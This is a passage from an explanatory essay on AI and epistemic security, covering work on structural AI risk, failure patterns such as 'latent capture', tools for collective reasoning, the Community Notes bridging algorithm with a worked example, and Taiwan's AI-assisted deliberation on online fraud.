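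One objection is that states that don't rely on their citizens for income do not always neglect them. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Another objection is that loyal AI advisers could warn people about what was happening and help them resist. That depends on people being able to judge the advice, which is a matter of epistemic security.

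The paper seems to draw more on research on structural risk than on the 2020 Cambridge report. None of the paper's authors worked on that report, and one of them, David Krueger, had argued in 2023 that "structural" was often the best description of AI risk. He may well have known of the report, though, since he taught at Cambridge for several years after it came out. This evidence comes only from careers and arguments, so it can't rule out that the report influenced the paper more directly.

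Other recent work is closer to the original concept. *AI Epistemic Risks* is certainly connected to the earlier research, because Seger co-wrote it. Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, studies how a society might stay able to find the truth when people get their information through AI. He names four patterns of failure, including "synchronization collapse", in which sources that look diverse are secretly coupled, and "latent capture", in which someone controls the infrastructure and so doesn't need to control the content. The first is much the same danger as the uniform answers that worry Marchal and colleagues, and the second resembles the case of the foreign superpower in the Demos workshops.

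### Tools for reasoning together

Some AI safety groups now want to build tools as well as describe dangers. In March 2025 Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that people can influence the order in which AI abilities arrive, and should speed up those that help society understand its situation and coordinate. The same year the Future of Life Foundation, which sets up projects to steer technology away from large risks, ran a twelve-week fellowship for people building AI tools for human reasoning.

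A tool that millions of people already see is Community Notes on X, which lets users attach corrections to posts. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win every time, so the program looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

where μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. What remains, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain, and the program shows a note if this exceeds roughly 0.4. Suppose that the average rating is 0.5 and that users fall into two equal camps, at +1 and −1. If one camp gives a note 1 and the other gives it 0, viewpoint explains everything, *i*ₙ is 0 and the note stays hidden. If both camps give it 0.95, *i*ₙ is 0.45 and everyone sees it.

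Since July 2025 X has let AI systems write notes too, but people still rate the notes. This removes only part of the delay. An AI can draft a correction in seconds, but enough people from both camps still have to read and rate it, and the false name in Southport spread within hours. Both camps can also agree on something false. Residents of Santa Ana from both parties, for example, might have rated a warning about the viper as helpful.

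Taiwan has used such tools to help make policy. In 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 people to ask about online fraud, which often used deepfakes of celebrities in advertisements. About 450 of those who volunteered then met online in small groups, where software moderated the discussions and AI helped summarise them. They largely agreed that platforms should be held responsible for fraudulent advertisements, and a law passed that summer required platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. The government might have passed the law anyway, but it could point to ordinary citizens who had discussed the idea and supported it.

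Most of these projects did not grow out of the Cambridge study. Taiwan's experiments with online deliberation began in 2014, four years before the first workshop, and Forethought bases its case on the timing of AI progress. The projects still do some of what the 2020 researchers meant by "signal boosting". Demos has also been running its own digital democracy experiment, called Waves. Most of the tools are limited because people have to choose to use them. Someone who already distrusts the government is unlikely to answer its text message, and a resident who must leave home within an hour has no time to deliberate.
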